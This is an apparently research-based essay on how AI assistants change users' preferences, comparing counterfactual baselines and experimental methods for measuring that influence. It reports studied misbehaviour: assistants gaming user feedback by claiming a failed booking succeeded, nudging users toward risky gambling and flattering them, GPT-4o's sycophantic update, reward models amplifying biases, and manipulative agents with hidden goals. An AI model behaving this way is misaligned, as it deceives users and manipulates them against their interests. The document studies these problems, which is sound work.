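| Encouraged a harmful habit (therapy-talk) | No | No |
| Claimed that a failed booking had succeeded (booking-assistance) | No | No |
| Talked the user out of booking (booking-assistance) | Yes, if it worked | Yes, if it worked |
| Steered an undecided user towards a risk (action-advice) | Yes | Yes |
| Agreed with extreme opinions (political-questions) | No | No |

In therapy-talk, the simulated user's wish existed before the assistant wrote anything. According to the rating instructions, a gameable overspender "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend". If Williams and colleagues had rewarded the assistant according to what the user would have wanted without the conversation, they would have trained the same assistant, and it would have targeted the same 2% of users.

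Real people are more conflicted. One of the paper's invented users is a 49-year-old IT manager who has tried several times to stop smoking. He has just learned that he has high blood pressure, and he asks the chatbot whether it's too late to quit. He wants to stop, but he may also want to hear that there is no point. Encouraging him to smoke scores badly against the first wish and well against the second. He had both wishes before he opened the chat, so asking what he would have wanted without the conversation doesn't tell the developer which one to use. If the encouragement strengthened his desire to keep smoking, that baseline could at least detect that part of the harm.

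The same is true of political-questions, where the simulated users had fixed political views and wanted agreement from the start. An assistant's agreement might shift a real person's views toward an extreme, but the simulation left this out.

The user with the false booking confirmation wants a ticket both before and after the conversation, and he gives a high rating because he thinks he has one. Whichever set of preferences a scorer uses, they will mark the outcome down only if they know the booking failed, so the shift term is zero either way. To catch the lie, the developer needs a scorer who can see the failed tool call. The made-up evidence in the Old Bailey cases raises the same difficulty, because it changes what the juror believes, while the juror may want a correct verdict throughout.

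If the assistant talks the user out of the trip by raising doubts about the weather, he no longer wants the ticket, so nothing has gone wrong by his new preferences. But he would still want to go if the conversation hadn't happened, so the assistant has failed him by the counterfactual baseline. Using that baseline might therefore have caught the behaviour that the filter missed. However, the ratings don't show how many simulated users really changed their minds. A low score could also be unfair, because raising doubts may have been good advice if the weather was going to be terrible.

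Action-advice is the clearest case of an induced preference shift. The simulated user was "very unsure", and the assistant's reply made him more likely to choose the risky action. Suppose he tries online bingo and enjoys it. That outcome scores well under his later preferences but much lower under the preferences he would have had without the reply.

Even here, the baseline protects him only weakly, because an undecided user has no firm preference for the assistant to violate. Scoring by his baseline may remove the reward for steering him without penalising it much. He might have tried bingo anyway. In a simulation, a developer could estimate how likely he was to do so before the assistant replied, but she can't observe this for a real person. The higher rating also came partly from his mood, because the instructions described the user as emotional and likely to rate replies by how he felt.

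Williams and colleagues call these cases *feedback gaming* rather than tampering with the user, because "tampering" suggests deeper and more lasting changes, such as changes in values. They think the assistants mostly exploited flaws in how users gave ratings, although they acknowledge that one could also model this as changing the user's reward function.

A developer who adopts the baseline would still need a scorer with accurate information about what the assistant did, and limits on what the assistant may encourage, even when the user wanted it before the conversation. The filters were meant to provide both but only partly succeeded.

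### Thumbs data from real users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the rollout on 25 April and began withdrawing the update three days later.

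The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that several changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data had probably amplified the problem. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of training on thumbs ratings.

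Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but none of its release checks specifically measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, but the trial didn't show why. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

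OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from a few days earlier, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily instead. This might discourage flattery that people soon tire of. But Alice's developer was also maximising her future satisfaction, which rewarded soothing her.

Sharma and colleagues looked separately at user ratings of Claude conversations with signs that the user had already come to harm. The share of thumbs-up ratings was still above average when users had visibly adopted false beliefs, but well below average when they had acted against their own values or taken on judgements that weren't really theirs. The signs of these last two harms often included expressions of regret, which probably explains the low ratings. Users can mark an assistant down for harm they have noticed, but someone who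 has come to believe a falsehood usually doesn't know it.

The reward model in ordinary training might correct for this, since developers also train it to reward honesty and harmlessness. Sharma and colleagues tested whether such a model favours *disempowering* replies, such as ones that make a value judgement for the user instead of helping her make her own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations that might prompt such a reply, and the researchers kept the 360 that most often produced one in a preliminary test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each.

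They used *best-of-N sampling*, in which the reward model selects the highest-scoring of N replies. A larger N gives the reward model more influence over the result, so if it favoured disempowering replies, their share of the selected replies would rise. The share changed little as N increased. Two artificial reward models, one that always selected a disempowering reply when it could and one that always avoided them, showed how far the share could have moved in each direction.

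This result is more reassuring than the thumbs data, but a roughly neutral reward model would still do little to protect users. The prompts were deliberately provocative and don't represent ordinary use. The model that labelled the replies was also inconsistent, and sometimes labelled identical advice differently because one reply added a phrase such as "but you know best". A reply can also disempower a user without changing her preferences, as when she asks whether she should leave her job, gets a direct answer, and still wants what she wanted before.

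### Skewed data from unchanged raters

A model can also distort its own training without changing what anyone wants. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) examines how this can happen when annotators compare answers the model has written. The annotators record which answer is better, but not why. If the model's better answers also tend to mention a certain brand, annotators will often choose answers that mention it. The reward model may then learn to reward the brand name as well as the quality, and further training makes the name more common. Hahm and colleagues call this *alignment tampering*. It differs from user tampering, in which a recommender changes its users' opinions.

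To demonstrate the effect, they trained a model to link quality with a harmless bias. When a prompt contained the words "can you", roughly half of the model's answers were good and included the word "AI", while the others were poorer and didn't. They then had GPT-4.1 compare the answers as an annotator would. Only the preferred answer included "AI" in 41% of the pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 0.12%. Human annotators produced a similar imbalance, with 36% against 1.3%.

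The reward model trained on these comparisons scored the answer with "AI" higher in 77% of new pairs whose content was otherwise similar. After reinforcement learning, practically every answer included the word, up from 19% at the start. In best-of-N tests, Hahm and colleagues found similar growth in nine other biases, including sexism, promotion of Nike and self-preservation. When they made the biased answers no better than the others, the bias didn't grow.

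They also used the skewed comparisons to train two models that had no built-in link between quality and bias. The effect was smaller, with the share of answers containing the word rising from 10% to 21% in one model and from 11% to 15% in the other. Reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features slowed the growth in some tests, but the answers also improved less. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether a model would develop a link between quality and bias in ordinary training.

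The annotators in this experiment wanted good answers and chose them. They would have had the same preferences if they had never seen the model's answers, so scoring by a counterfactual baseline would correct nothing. The baseline could even acquire the same fault if a developer estimated users' preferences from their choices between the model's own answers, because the estimate might include a liking for the word "AI" that none of the users had.

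## Which "without the conversation"? Choosing the baseline

To score the advice about online bingo by what the user would have wanted without it, a developer has to decide what would have happened instead. The user might have forgotten the idea, looked up the odds, or asked the colleague who suggested it. The developer also has to decide whether this alternative begins before the reply, before the conversation, or before the user first used an assistant. Researchers who study recommender systems and the side effects of AI have proposed several answers, and two of them can lead to opposite scores for the same behaviour.

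### Initial preferences

The simplest baseline is what the user wanted at the start. Carroll and colleagues call the resulting objective *initial reward*:

E[ Rθ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + Rθ₀(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + Rθ₀(s_H−1, a_H−1, s_H) ]

One option is to score every step by what the person wanted in her first state, θ₀, even if she changes later. A developer can measure that state by asking her before the conversation begins, without predicting anything. This baseline also seems to remove the reason for changing her, because her later opinions don't affect the score.

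The drawback is *preference lock-in*, in which a system holds a person to earlier preferences and hinders legitimate change. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot with a user called Charlie. The developer learns what Charlie wants, then trains the chatbot on long simulated conversations scored by those wants. If Charlie endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought when the developer learned his wants, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he was about to question them himself.

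Lock-in can also mean getting in someone's way. In another example, a person and a robot play a cooperative cooking game, putting onions in pots and delivering plates of soup. At first the person cares about the score and about delivering plates, but doing either job makes them like it more. Delivering a single onion would move them halfway towards caring only about onions. A robot trained on initial reward has an incentive to block the person from putting an onion in a pot, even when it would help the score, because someone who has come to like onions will deliver fewer plates.

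### Natural preference shifts

The second candidate lets preferences develop as they would have done without the system. Carroll and colleagues call it *natural shifts reward*:

E[ Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | π_noop) · Rθ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

The score for each step is an average over the states the person might have been in by then under the inaction policy, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose that without the assistant, the woman who missed her brother's birthday dinner would have had a 70% chance of still wanting to apologise the next day and a 30% chance of having let it go. Her wish to apologise would then get 70% of the weight in that day's score.

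If Bob starts out uninfluenced, the two objectives give the same result. He would have stayed uninfluenced without the system, so natural Bob scores every step under both, and the best policy is to leave him alone.

They part when Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist:

| Policy over three steps | Initial reward | Natural shifts reward |
|---|---|---|
| Never show conspiracy content | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | −100 + 10 + 10 = −80 |
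| Show it once, then stop | 100 − 100 − 100 = −100 | 100 + 10 + 10 = 120 |
| Always show it | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | 100 − 100 − 100 = −100 |

Under initial reward, the system does best by keeping Bob a conspiracy theorist. If he recovered by chance, its best policy would be to make him one again. Under natural shifts reward, Bob's influenced preferences are used to score only the first step, because one step of inaction would have returned him to his natural state. The best policy is therefore to show him one more piece of conspiracy content and then stop.

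This result depends on the system planning all three steps at once and keeping the same baseline throughout. If it instead recalculates the baseline before every step, starting from Bob's current state, its first plan is to show him one piece of content and then stop. But Bob is still a conspiracy theorist after that step, so the system makes the same plan again and never stops. In an appendix, Carroll and colleagues list the best policies under this kind of re-planning, including one for natural shifts reward that keeps Bob influenced, just as initial reward does. A developer who calculated a new baseline at the start of each chat would run the same risk.

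Bob also recovers unusually fast. If he needed six months, the natural-shift scores would come from a conspiracy theorist for that whole time. If he never recovered, the two objectives would be identical.

The two rewards can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose Bob starts out natural, but his friends would have turned him into a conspiracy theorist after one step anyway. Natural shifts reward gives 10 + 100 + 100 = 210 points to a system that waits one step and then shows him conspiracy content, and −190 to one that never does. Initial reward gives the same systems −190 and 30, respectively. Many people would prefer initial reward here and natural shifts reward in the table above, so neither is safer in general.

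### When the baseline itself favours changing someone

Judging by earlier preferences doesn't always remove the reason for changing people, though it was meant to. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In it, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will hate the life.

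Without the assistant, Derek would go on wanting to be a poet without becoming one, so his initial and natural preferences are the same, and favour poetry. Under either objective, the assistant's best policy is to push him into writing and keep him at it, although Derek, once he is living this life, rates it −10 at every step. His unhappiness is a side effect of giving him what he wanted, and the assistant gains nothing from it.

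Carroll and colleagues count the outcome as undesirable but accept that readers may disagree. One could defend the assistant on the grounds that Derek never asked to be happy. Either way, the assistant has changed him a great deal, and the shift term is negative because the outcome scores lower under his new preferences than under the baseline. A developer who looked only for users the assistant had made easier to please would miss him.

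A second example, rather implausible by the paper's own account, is closer to what people ask of assistants. A man drinks one unit of water a day and would like to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An AI system can make him anxious about dehydration until he aims for three and drinks two. By his original preferences, this scores 0, up from −1. By his new preferences, which include the anxiety, it scores −5. Frightening him scores better than leaving him alone under both initial reward and natural shifts reward. An assistant asked to help with a diet might exaggerate the dangers of sugar for the same reason.

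Natural shifts reward can also undo the protection that a long horizon gives against clickbait. Carroll and colleagues use ordinary news as the inaction policy in their clickbait example, and a user who had seen only ordinary news would still trust the recommender. Natural shifts reward therefore scores every piece of clickbait as that user would, even after the real user has lost her trust, so the best policy is to show only clickbait.

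Something similar could happen with an assistant. Suppose a user discovers halfway through a conversation that the assistant has been inventing references, and she rates every later reply poorly. The person she would have been without the conversation wouldn't know this and might rate the same replies well. A developer could avoid this problem by taking only the user's wants from the baseline and letting the scorer use everything the user has since learned. That requires separating wants from beliefs, which Carroll and colleagues doubt anyone can do cleanly.

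### Random recommendations

Natural shifts reward needs an inaction policy, but a recommender that recommends nothing isn't much of a recommender. In their earlier paper on recommender systems, Carroll and colleagues look for a workable substitute. They don't try to define which changes in users are bad. They name some changes that they are willing to trust, which they call *safe shifts*, and measure how far a recommender departs from them:

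D = Σₜ E[ xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ ]

xₜ is the item the user picks at step t, uₜ is her preferences at that step, and uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ is the preferences she would have had under a safe shift. Multiplying an item by a set of preferences gives the item's value to someone with those preferences. D is the sum of the shift term over all steps.

Their first candidate for a safe shift is no shift, which means using the user's initial preferences throughout. They call this "very crude", since people change their minds all the time. Their second candidate is a natural shift, ideally the way preferences would develop in an omniscient user who could access and absorb all the content. Nobody can collect data from such a user, so they substitute one who receives random recommendations. Random choice prevents the recommender from steering the user, although the user still sees only a small sample of the content.

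In their simulation, the myopic recommender did better than the long-horizon one on both baselines, users' initial preferences and their natural ones. Measured by natural preferences, the myopic recommender scored 2.01 and the long-horizon one scored −1.09. The long-horizon recommender did even worse on this baseline than on initial preferences, because users who saw random recommendations tended to drift in the opposite direction from where it was pushing them. The agreement between the two baselines may depend on how the researchers built the simulated users.

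Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, compared three baselines in the simulated news service that Krueger and colleagues had built. In their notation, z is the part of the world that the system should have no incentive to control, which here means the readers' interests, and s is everything else. They replaced the readers' real interests n steps ahead with a stand-in, z̄:

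- A *policy baseline* draws z̄ from p_π̄(zₜ₊ₙ | sₜ, zₜ), the interests readers would have developed under some other policy π̄. They used a policy that picks articles at random.
- A *state baseline* draws z̄ from a rule, p̂(zₜ₊ₙ | zₜ, sₜ), for how interests usually develop. Their rule made each reader's favourite topic slightly more of a favourite at every step.
- A *fixed state* sets z̄ = zₜ, which freezes interests as they are. In the experiment, this meant the interests readers had at the start.

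The researchers then selected recommenders by how well they would have done with readers who had these stand-in interests. All three baselines slowed the change in readers by similar amounts, with the random policy marginally ahead, and did little harm to accuracy. This suggests a crude baseline can be much better than none. But even a recommender that learned nothing and picked articles at random changed readers somewhat, because the simulated readers came to like whatever they saw.

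Farquhar and colleagues also require that any baseline not depend, even indirectly, on the action the system is choosing. A developer would break this condition by inferring what a user originally wanted from things she said late in the conversation, because the assistant could then improve its score by influencing what she said.

The random baseline is hard to transfer to assistants. Nobody would keep talking to an assistant that answered with random words. A developer could pick at random from a set of sensible replies, some advising the woman to apologise and others advising her to wait, but would first have to decide which replies were sensible. Researchers haven't settled on a neutral baseline for social media either. Carroll and colleagues report that some studies compare a platform with a different recommender or with no platform at all, but that the most common choice is a feed that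 shows the newest posts first, which has no obvious equivalent in conversations.

### Baselines from research on side effects

The same difficulty came up earlier in research on robots and other agents that do damage on the way to a goal. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward at each step:

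r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

The function *d* measures how far the world has moved from a baseline state s′, and β sets the size of the penalty. The paper compares three baselines, each with a counterpart for a user's preferences.

One possible baseline is **the starting state**, s′ₜ = s₀. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test worlds, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer, and the agent only has to cross the room. Once the customer eats the sushi, the world can't return to its starting state, so an agent with this baseline takes the sushi off the belt. They call this *interference*. An assistant penalized for any departure from the user's initial preferences would have a similar reason to interfere. If the woman's husband persuaded her over dinner that her brother didn't mind, the assistant would gain by talking her out of it.

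The **inaction** baseline, s′ₜ = sₜ⁽⁰⁾, is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing from the beginning. The agent now leaves the sushi alone, because the customer would have eaten it anyway. In another test, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from the belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so every step with an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline, and the agent puts the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*. Suppose a student asks an assistant to help her enjoy French so that she can pass an exam. If the assistant is penalized for the distance between her preferences and the ones she would have had without it, it could have a reason to put her off French once she has passed.

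The natural shifts reward doesn't have this particular fault, because it uses the baseline preferences to score what happens and doesn't penalise the student simply for having preferences that differ from the baseline.

The **stepwise inaction** baseline, s′ₜ = sₜ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾, is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing in place of its last action. The agent is then penalized for each change only once, when it makes the change, so it has no reason to offset the change later. This baseline can miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is already falling by the next step, so it breaks in the baseline too. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate what would follow from both the current state and the baseline state if the agent did nothing from then on, and compare the results. For an assistant, this would mean considering how a remark affects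 the user after she has thought about it for a week, as well as right after she reads it.

The simulated futures don't solve everything. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020) describes an agent that has to open a door to go to the shop. Once the door is open, the stepwise baseline includes the open door, so the agent has no incentive to close it. Something similar happens in the birthday case. After the assistant tells the woman that her brother could have called, her resentment is part of the baseline for the next reply. The assistant gains nothing by correcting the impression, and if a developer uses this baseline to score outcomes, the scores come from a user who is already resentful.

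In the comments on the post, a reader asked why a baseline shouldn't distinguish good defaults from bad ones. Vika replied that a baseline is meant to describe what happens by default, not what should happen. Its purpose is to avoid penalising the agent for things it didn't cause. The counterfactual baseline has the same limit. It can help a developer separate the assistant's influence from everyone else's, but it gives no reason to think the user's preferences would have been good without the assistant.

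### What the user would have done instead

"Doing nothing" has at least two meanings. Krakovna and colleagues use a baseline in which the agent is present but takes no action, and mention an earlier proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein in which nobody turns the system on. The difference may be small for a robot crossing a room, but it is large for an assistant. A user who types a question and gets no reply becomes annoyed and tries again, whereas a user who has no assistant searches the web, asks a friend, or leaves the matter alone.

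When researchers study the influence of chatbots, they choose a reference condition for the people who don't have the conversation in question. Three possible ones would work out differently in the birthday case:

| Reference condition | What the woman does instead | What counts as the assistant's influence |
|---|---|---|
| No contact | Thinks it over alone | Everything that came from the conversation, including facts she could have found elsewhere |
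| Neutral information page | Reads general advice on apologising | Whatever the conversation added to such advice |
| Conversation on another topic | Asks the assistant for a recipe | What it told her about her brother, but not the effects of chatting in general |

The *no contact* baseline captures the most influence, but it also counts useful information as influence. If the assistant correctly tells a user that his train doesn't run on Sundays, he may give up the trip and no longer want a ticket. Under this baseline, the assistant has changed what he wants, although reading a timetable would have had the same effect.

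*A neutral information page* avoids this, but somebody has to write it. *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025) reports a trial with four groups: one talked with a chatbot, one read a single AI-written message, one read material from experts, and one received no message. None of the first three groups differed from the no-message group in how much weight they gave to 13 possible reasons for hesitating. Both AI groups said they felt more comfortable discussing screening with a doctor than the no-message and expert-material groups did, so information alone probably doesn't explain that effect. The single AI message also serves as a baseline for the chatbot, since it removes the back-and-forth. But people spent an average of 393 seconds with the chatbot, 180 more than with the message, so any difference between those two groups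 could come from the extra time.

A search engine is a more realistic alternative than a page that someone has prepared. *Search or Chat?* (2026) compares people who used a chatbot to look into a debated topic with people who used a search engine. The shares of people whose attitudes stayed the same, strengthened, weakened or reversed were similar in both groups. Compared with search, the chatbot had little effect on how often people changed their attitudes. But only 67.7% of the search group kept the same attitude, so a comparison with people who used neither tool might have found a larger effect. The two groups could also have moved in different directions, because an attitude can strengthen on either side of a debate.

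*A conversation on another topic* controls for the time, attention and novelty of talking to a machine. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a trial in which people chatted with an AI for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, about personal topics, nonpersonal topics or whatever they liked. Emotional support made up 43.1% of conversations in the personal group, almost none in the nonpersonal group, and 9.6% in the free-choice group, which is closest to ordinary use. Comparing the personal and nonpersonal groups shows the effect of personal topics, but it would miss any effect that a month of daily chatting had on both groups, such as making people more willing to confide in an AI.

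The right baseline depends on which harm the developer is worried about. If she wants to know whether the assistant slants its advice, an information page or a search engine is suitable. If she is worried that people are coming to depend on chatbots, no contact is better, because using a conversation on another topic as the baseline would remove part of the effect she wants to measure.

A developer could also try to approximate real life by combining the alternatives, weighting each by how likely the user was to choose it. The formula for natural shifts reward allows this because it already weights the person's possible states by their probabilities. If a user would have searched the web half the time and asked a friend the other half, each alternative would make up half of the baseline.

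This becomes a problem when the likely alternative is another AI assistant. Suppose the woman talks to Claude but would otherwise have talked to ChatGPT, and both would have taken her side equally strongly. Claude's influence compared with the alternative is then zero, and ChatGPT's would be too if its developer used Claude as the baseline. Both companies could report that their assistant had changed nothing, even though she would have written to her brother if neither assistant had existed.

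One option is to use a reference assistant that no company is trying to promote as the baseline. In a comment on Vika's post, TurnTrout suggested training a "dumber" policy to stand in for inaction, so that the baseline would reflect what normally happens. For assistants, this might be a plain model that answers the question and offers no opinion on the user's conduct. It must not have the habits the developer is trying to detect, which is hard to guarantee if she trained it on similar ratings.

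### Users who have talked to the assistant before

All of these baselines need a starting point, and earlier conversations with the assistant may already have influenced a regular user's starting point. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, for example, initial reward favours keeping him one, even if the same system made him one last month.

Small changes could add up without any single conversation looking bad. Suppose each conversation about her family lowers the woman's willingness to make up after a quarrel by a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale, and she doesn't recover in between. After twenty conversations she is two points less willing. If a developer starts the baseline at the twenty-first, the shift from that conversation is only a tenth of a point, which may be too small to detect. The developer will also be scoring the assistant by preferences it has already shifted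 by two points.

Asking users again periodically doesn't solve this. Carroll and colleagues point out that a person the system has locked in may repeat that she wants to stay as she is. Her answer would be sincere, like the thumbs-up in the birthday case.

The developer could instead start the baseline before the user's first conversation. This would count all twenty-one shifts, but it requires a record of what she wanted then, perhaps years ago, and an estimate of how she would have changed since. Her initial and natural preferences will usually be close over a few minutes, but over three years she may have had a child, changed jobs, or fallen out with her brother over something else, and the estimate has to allow for all of it. The developer may also have no record of the other assistants she used before this one.

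An early starting point can also discard changes that the user values. Diana was tired and didn't want to exercise until an AI trainer nudged her, but she may since have been happily active for a year. A baseline from before the first nudge might still treat her as someone who doesn't want to be pushed to exercise. Calling her present preferences contaminated assumes that the earlier influence was bad, and choosing an earlier baseline doesn't show that it was.

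Even a baseline from before the first conversation isn't entirely free of AI influence. Without an assistant, the woman might have asked a friend what to do about her brother, and the friend might have asked an AI assistant.

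## Measuring the shift in people

A developer who has chosen a baseline still has to measure how far users have moved from it. The obvious method, asking them the same question before and after the conversation, shows how much their answers changed but not how much the assistant changed them. For example, the woman who missed her brother's birthday dinner might rate her willingness to write to him at 5 out of 7 before the conversation and 3 afterwards, even if the assistant didn't cause the whole two-point drop.

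### Before and after

Several other things could have lowered her rating. Her temper may have risen during those minutes, as it might have without the conversation. The first question may have reminded her of an old quarrel. People also often give a slightly different number the second time, even when nothing has changed. And if researchers recruit only people with extreme ratings, some will have answered more extremely than usual that day, so their next answers will tend to be closer to the middle, an effect called *regression to the mean*.

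In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) had 304 people rate a statement on a slider from 0 to 100%, read an AI's response, and rate the statement again. The researchers recorded both whether people changed sides and how far the slider moved, since someone can stay on the same side but become much less sure. The largest changes followed detailed responses in a moderately confident tone. Surprisingly often, people moved away from the AI's position, often because they had misread it. Every trial included an AI response, so the experiment can compare styles of response but can't compare getting a response with getting none.

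To separate the assistant's effect from everything else, researchers assign people at random to the conversation or to a comparison condition, and question both groups twice. The estimate is then

(average change with the conversation) − (average change in the comparison group)

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, so moods and second thoughts should affect both equally.

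*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) used a comparison group to test how well an AI can talk people out of conspiracy theories. Participants described a theory they found convincing, an AI restated it, and they rated their confidence in the restatement from 0 to 100. The analysis included only people who rated it at 50 or above, so regression to the mean could lower their average even if the AI persuaded no one. In the second of two experiments, which had 903 participants, one group then discussed the theory with a model that argued against it, while a control group talked with the AI about cats and dogs, firefighters, or the American medical system. Average confidence fell by 14.6 points after the arguments and by 1.4 points after the control dialogue, so discussing the theory accounted for about 13 points of the drop. A third group read a single message tailored to their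 theory, and their confidence fell by 11.8 points.

Random assignment keeps the groups comparable only if people stay to the end. About 5% of the people who were argued with left before the second rating, compared with 2.4% of the control group. If the most stubborn believers were the ones who left, the average would exaggerate the effect. The researchers repeated the analysis assuming that no one who left had changed their mind, and the effect was still 12.5 points.

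A comparison group can also show that there is little to explain. In a paper for the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, Jiang, Guo and colleagues, in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, asked 266 people for their views on controversial topics. Two groups then spent at least ten minutes debating with a chatbot that took the opposite side, and in one of these groups the chatbot also had personal information about them. The control group read one opposing statement written by an AI and could search the web. On a five-point scale, people's answers moved by an average of 0.87 points with the ordinary chatbot and 0.93 with the personalised one. The control group moved by 0.75, and neither difference from it was statistically significant. (The group sizes in the results table add up to 249, although the paper gives the number analysed as 259.)

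These averages ignore direction, so someone who moved a point towards the chatbot's side counts the same as someone who moved a point away from it or whose answer changed by a point through carelessness. The study was also too small to rule out a modest effect. Its estimate for the ordinary chatbot is an extra 0.12 points of movement, with a margin of error from about −0.2 to 0.5. The chatbots moved further than the people did, by 1.2 points without personal information and 1.5 with it, so many participants may have faced little opposition by the end.

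### Why the result is an average

Two ratings matter for each user. Let Y₁ be the rating she gives after the conversation, and Y₀ the rating she would have given at the same moment without it. The change that the assistant induced in her is Y₁ − Y₀. If she had the conversation, nobody can observe her Y₀, and if she didn't, nobody can observe her Y₁. A randomised experiment gets round this by using different people:

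E[Y₁ − Y₀] = E[Y₁] − E[Y₀]

The people who had the conversation supply the average of Y₁, and the comparison group supplies the average of Y₀. Subtracting the second from the first gives the average effect, but not any particular user's Y₀. If an assistant makes half its users two points more willing to make up with a relative and the other half two points less willing, the average effect is zero even though the assistant changed every user.

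Two averages of similar size can also come from different patterns of individual change. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory, rating it between 25 and 75 out of 100. They randomly assigned each person to an AI that argued for the theory or one that argued against it. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, belief rose by an average of 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by an average of 12.1 when it argued against it. But arguing against the theory moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for arguing in favor. The AI arguing for the theory led many people to think it might have some truth to it, while the AI arguing against it led a smaller number to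 give it up almost entirely.

The researchers then looked for characteristics that predicted who would move. They estimated the gap between the effects of the two AIs at 17.5 points for the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 for the most movable quarter. People who trusted AI more moved further in either direction, and frequent users of AI moved less. Estimates like these are more specific than a single average, but they still describe groups of people who gave similar answers to a questionnaire. To score one conversation, a developer would have to predict that user's own Y₀.

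### What the AI is compared with

The 28-day trial described earlier is one of four studies in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. Two of the others were short experiments in which the choice of baseline makes a large difference. Participants recalled a significant emotional experience from the past month and chose whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then assigned them to one or the other, regardless of their choice, for a five-minute text chat. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other, and it had the same instructions as the human listeners, to be supportive and empathetic.

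Afterwards, participants chose a partner for the next time they had such an experience. Among those who had talked to an AI, 70.1% chose an AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. It would be easy to conclude that five minutes with an AI had won over a quarter of the participants. But most of them had wanted an AI to begin with, as the first choices of the people in the final sample show:

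| Group | Chose AI before | Chose AI after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talked to an AI (529 people) | 67.7% | 70.1% | +2.4 points |
| Talked to a person (415 people) | 62.2% | 45.5% | −16.7 points |

Of the final gap of 24.6 points, 5.5 existed before the conversations. Changes in the group that talked to an AI added 2.4 points, and changes in the group that talked to a person added the other 16.7. On this measure, chatting with a stranger changed people's choices far more than chatting with an AI did. One reason may be that people found strangers less judgmental than they had expected, by 1.2 points on a seven-point scale. Expecting people to be more judgmental than an AI was one of the strongest predictors of initially choosing the AI.

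The AI conversation made very little difference compared with what people wanted beforehand, but a difference of about 19 points compared with a conversation with a person, even after adjusting for different starting levels. The larger figure is also valid, since someone who worries that AI will replace human company should count it as a loss when a person never finds out that strangers are kinder than they expected. But a developer would mislead people by reporting that the assistant had made 19% of its users want more AI.

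The changes within each group need some caution because the two questions were worded differently. The first asked about the experience people had just recalled and offered another participant as the human alternative. The second asked about a future experience and offered "a human stranger". If the new wording alone made people less willing to choose an AI, the AI conversation must have raised their willingness by more than 2.4 points, and the human conversation must have lowered it by less than 16.7. The 19-point difference between the two changes would stay the same if the wording affected both groups equally. A third group with no conversation could have shown the effect of the wording, but neither experiment had one.

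The assignment wasn't perfectly random either. Anyone who waited more than three minutes for a human partner went to the AI group instead. A software error sent an entire batch of 50 people to the AI, and the researchers later discarded 34 of them to restore the balance. They also had to exclude more people from the human group than from the AI group, for instance because a partner had left. Any of these problems, or chance, could have contributed to the 5.5-point difference at the start. According to the paper, including everyone who had a conversation with their assigned partner didn't substantially change the results.

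In an experiment on manipulation, the comparison group talked to an AI that was trying to help. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, had 233 people choose on behalf of a fictional user, for example between four fitness trackers. One option suited the user's needs and budget, and the other three would have harmed the user in some way. Participants rated each option out of 10, talked with an AI for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. The neutral agent gave unbiased help. The manipulative agent had a hidden goal of promoting one of the harmful options, and a third agent had the same kind of goal plus a list of manipulation techniques. Average ratings for the shopping decisions changed as follows:

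| Agent | Best option | Harmful option that the manipulative agents promoted |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 6.22 → 7.22 | 5.53 → 5.74 |
| Manipulative | 6.41 → 5.81 | 5.54 → 7.04 |
| Manipulative, with techniques | 6.49 → 5.15 | 5.89 → 7.55 |

After talking to the manipulative agent, people rated the best option 0.6 points lower than before. People who talked to the neutral agent rated it one point higher than before, so the difference between the groups was 1.6 points. That difference is the right measure of the loss if the user would otherwise have had good advice, but it is too large if she would have had none, because she might never have noticed what was good about the best option.

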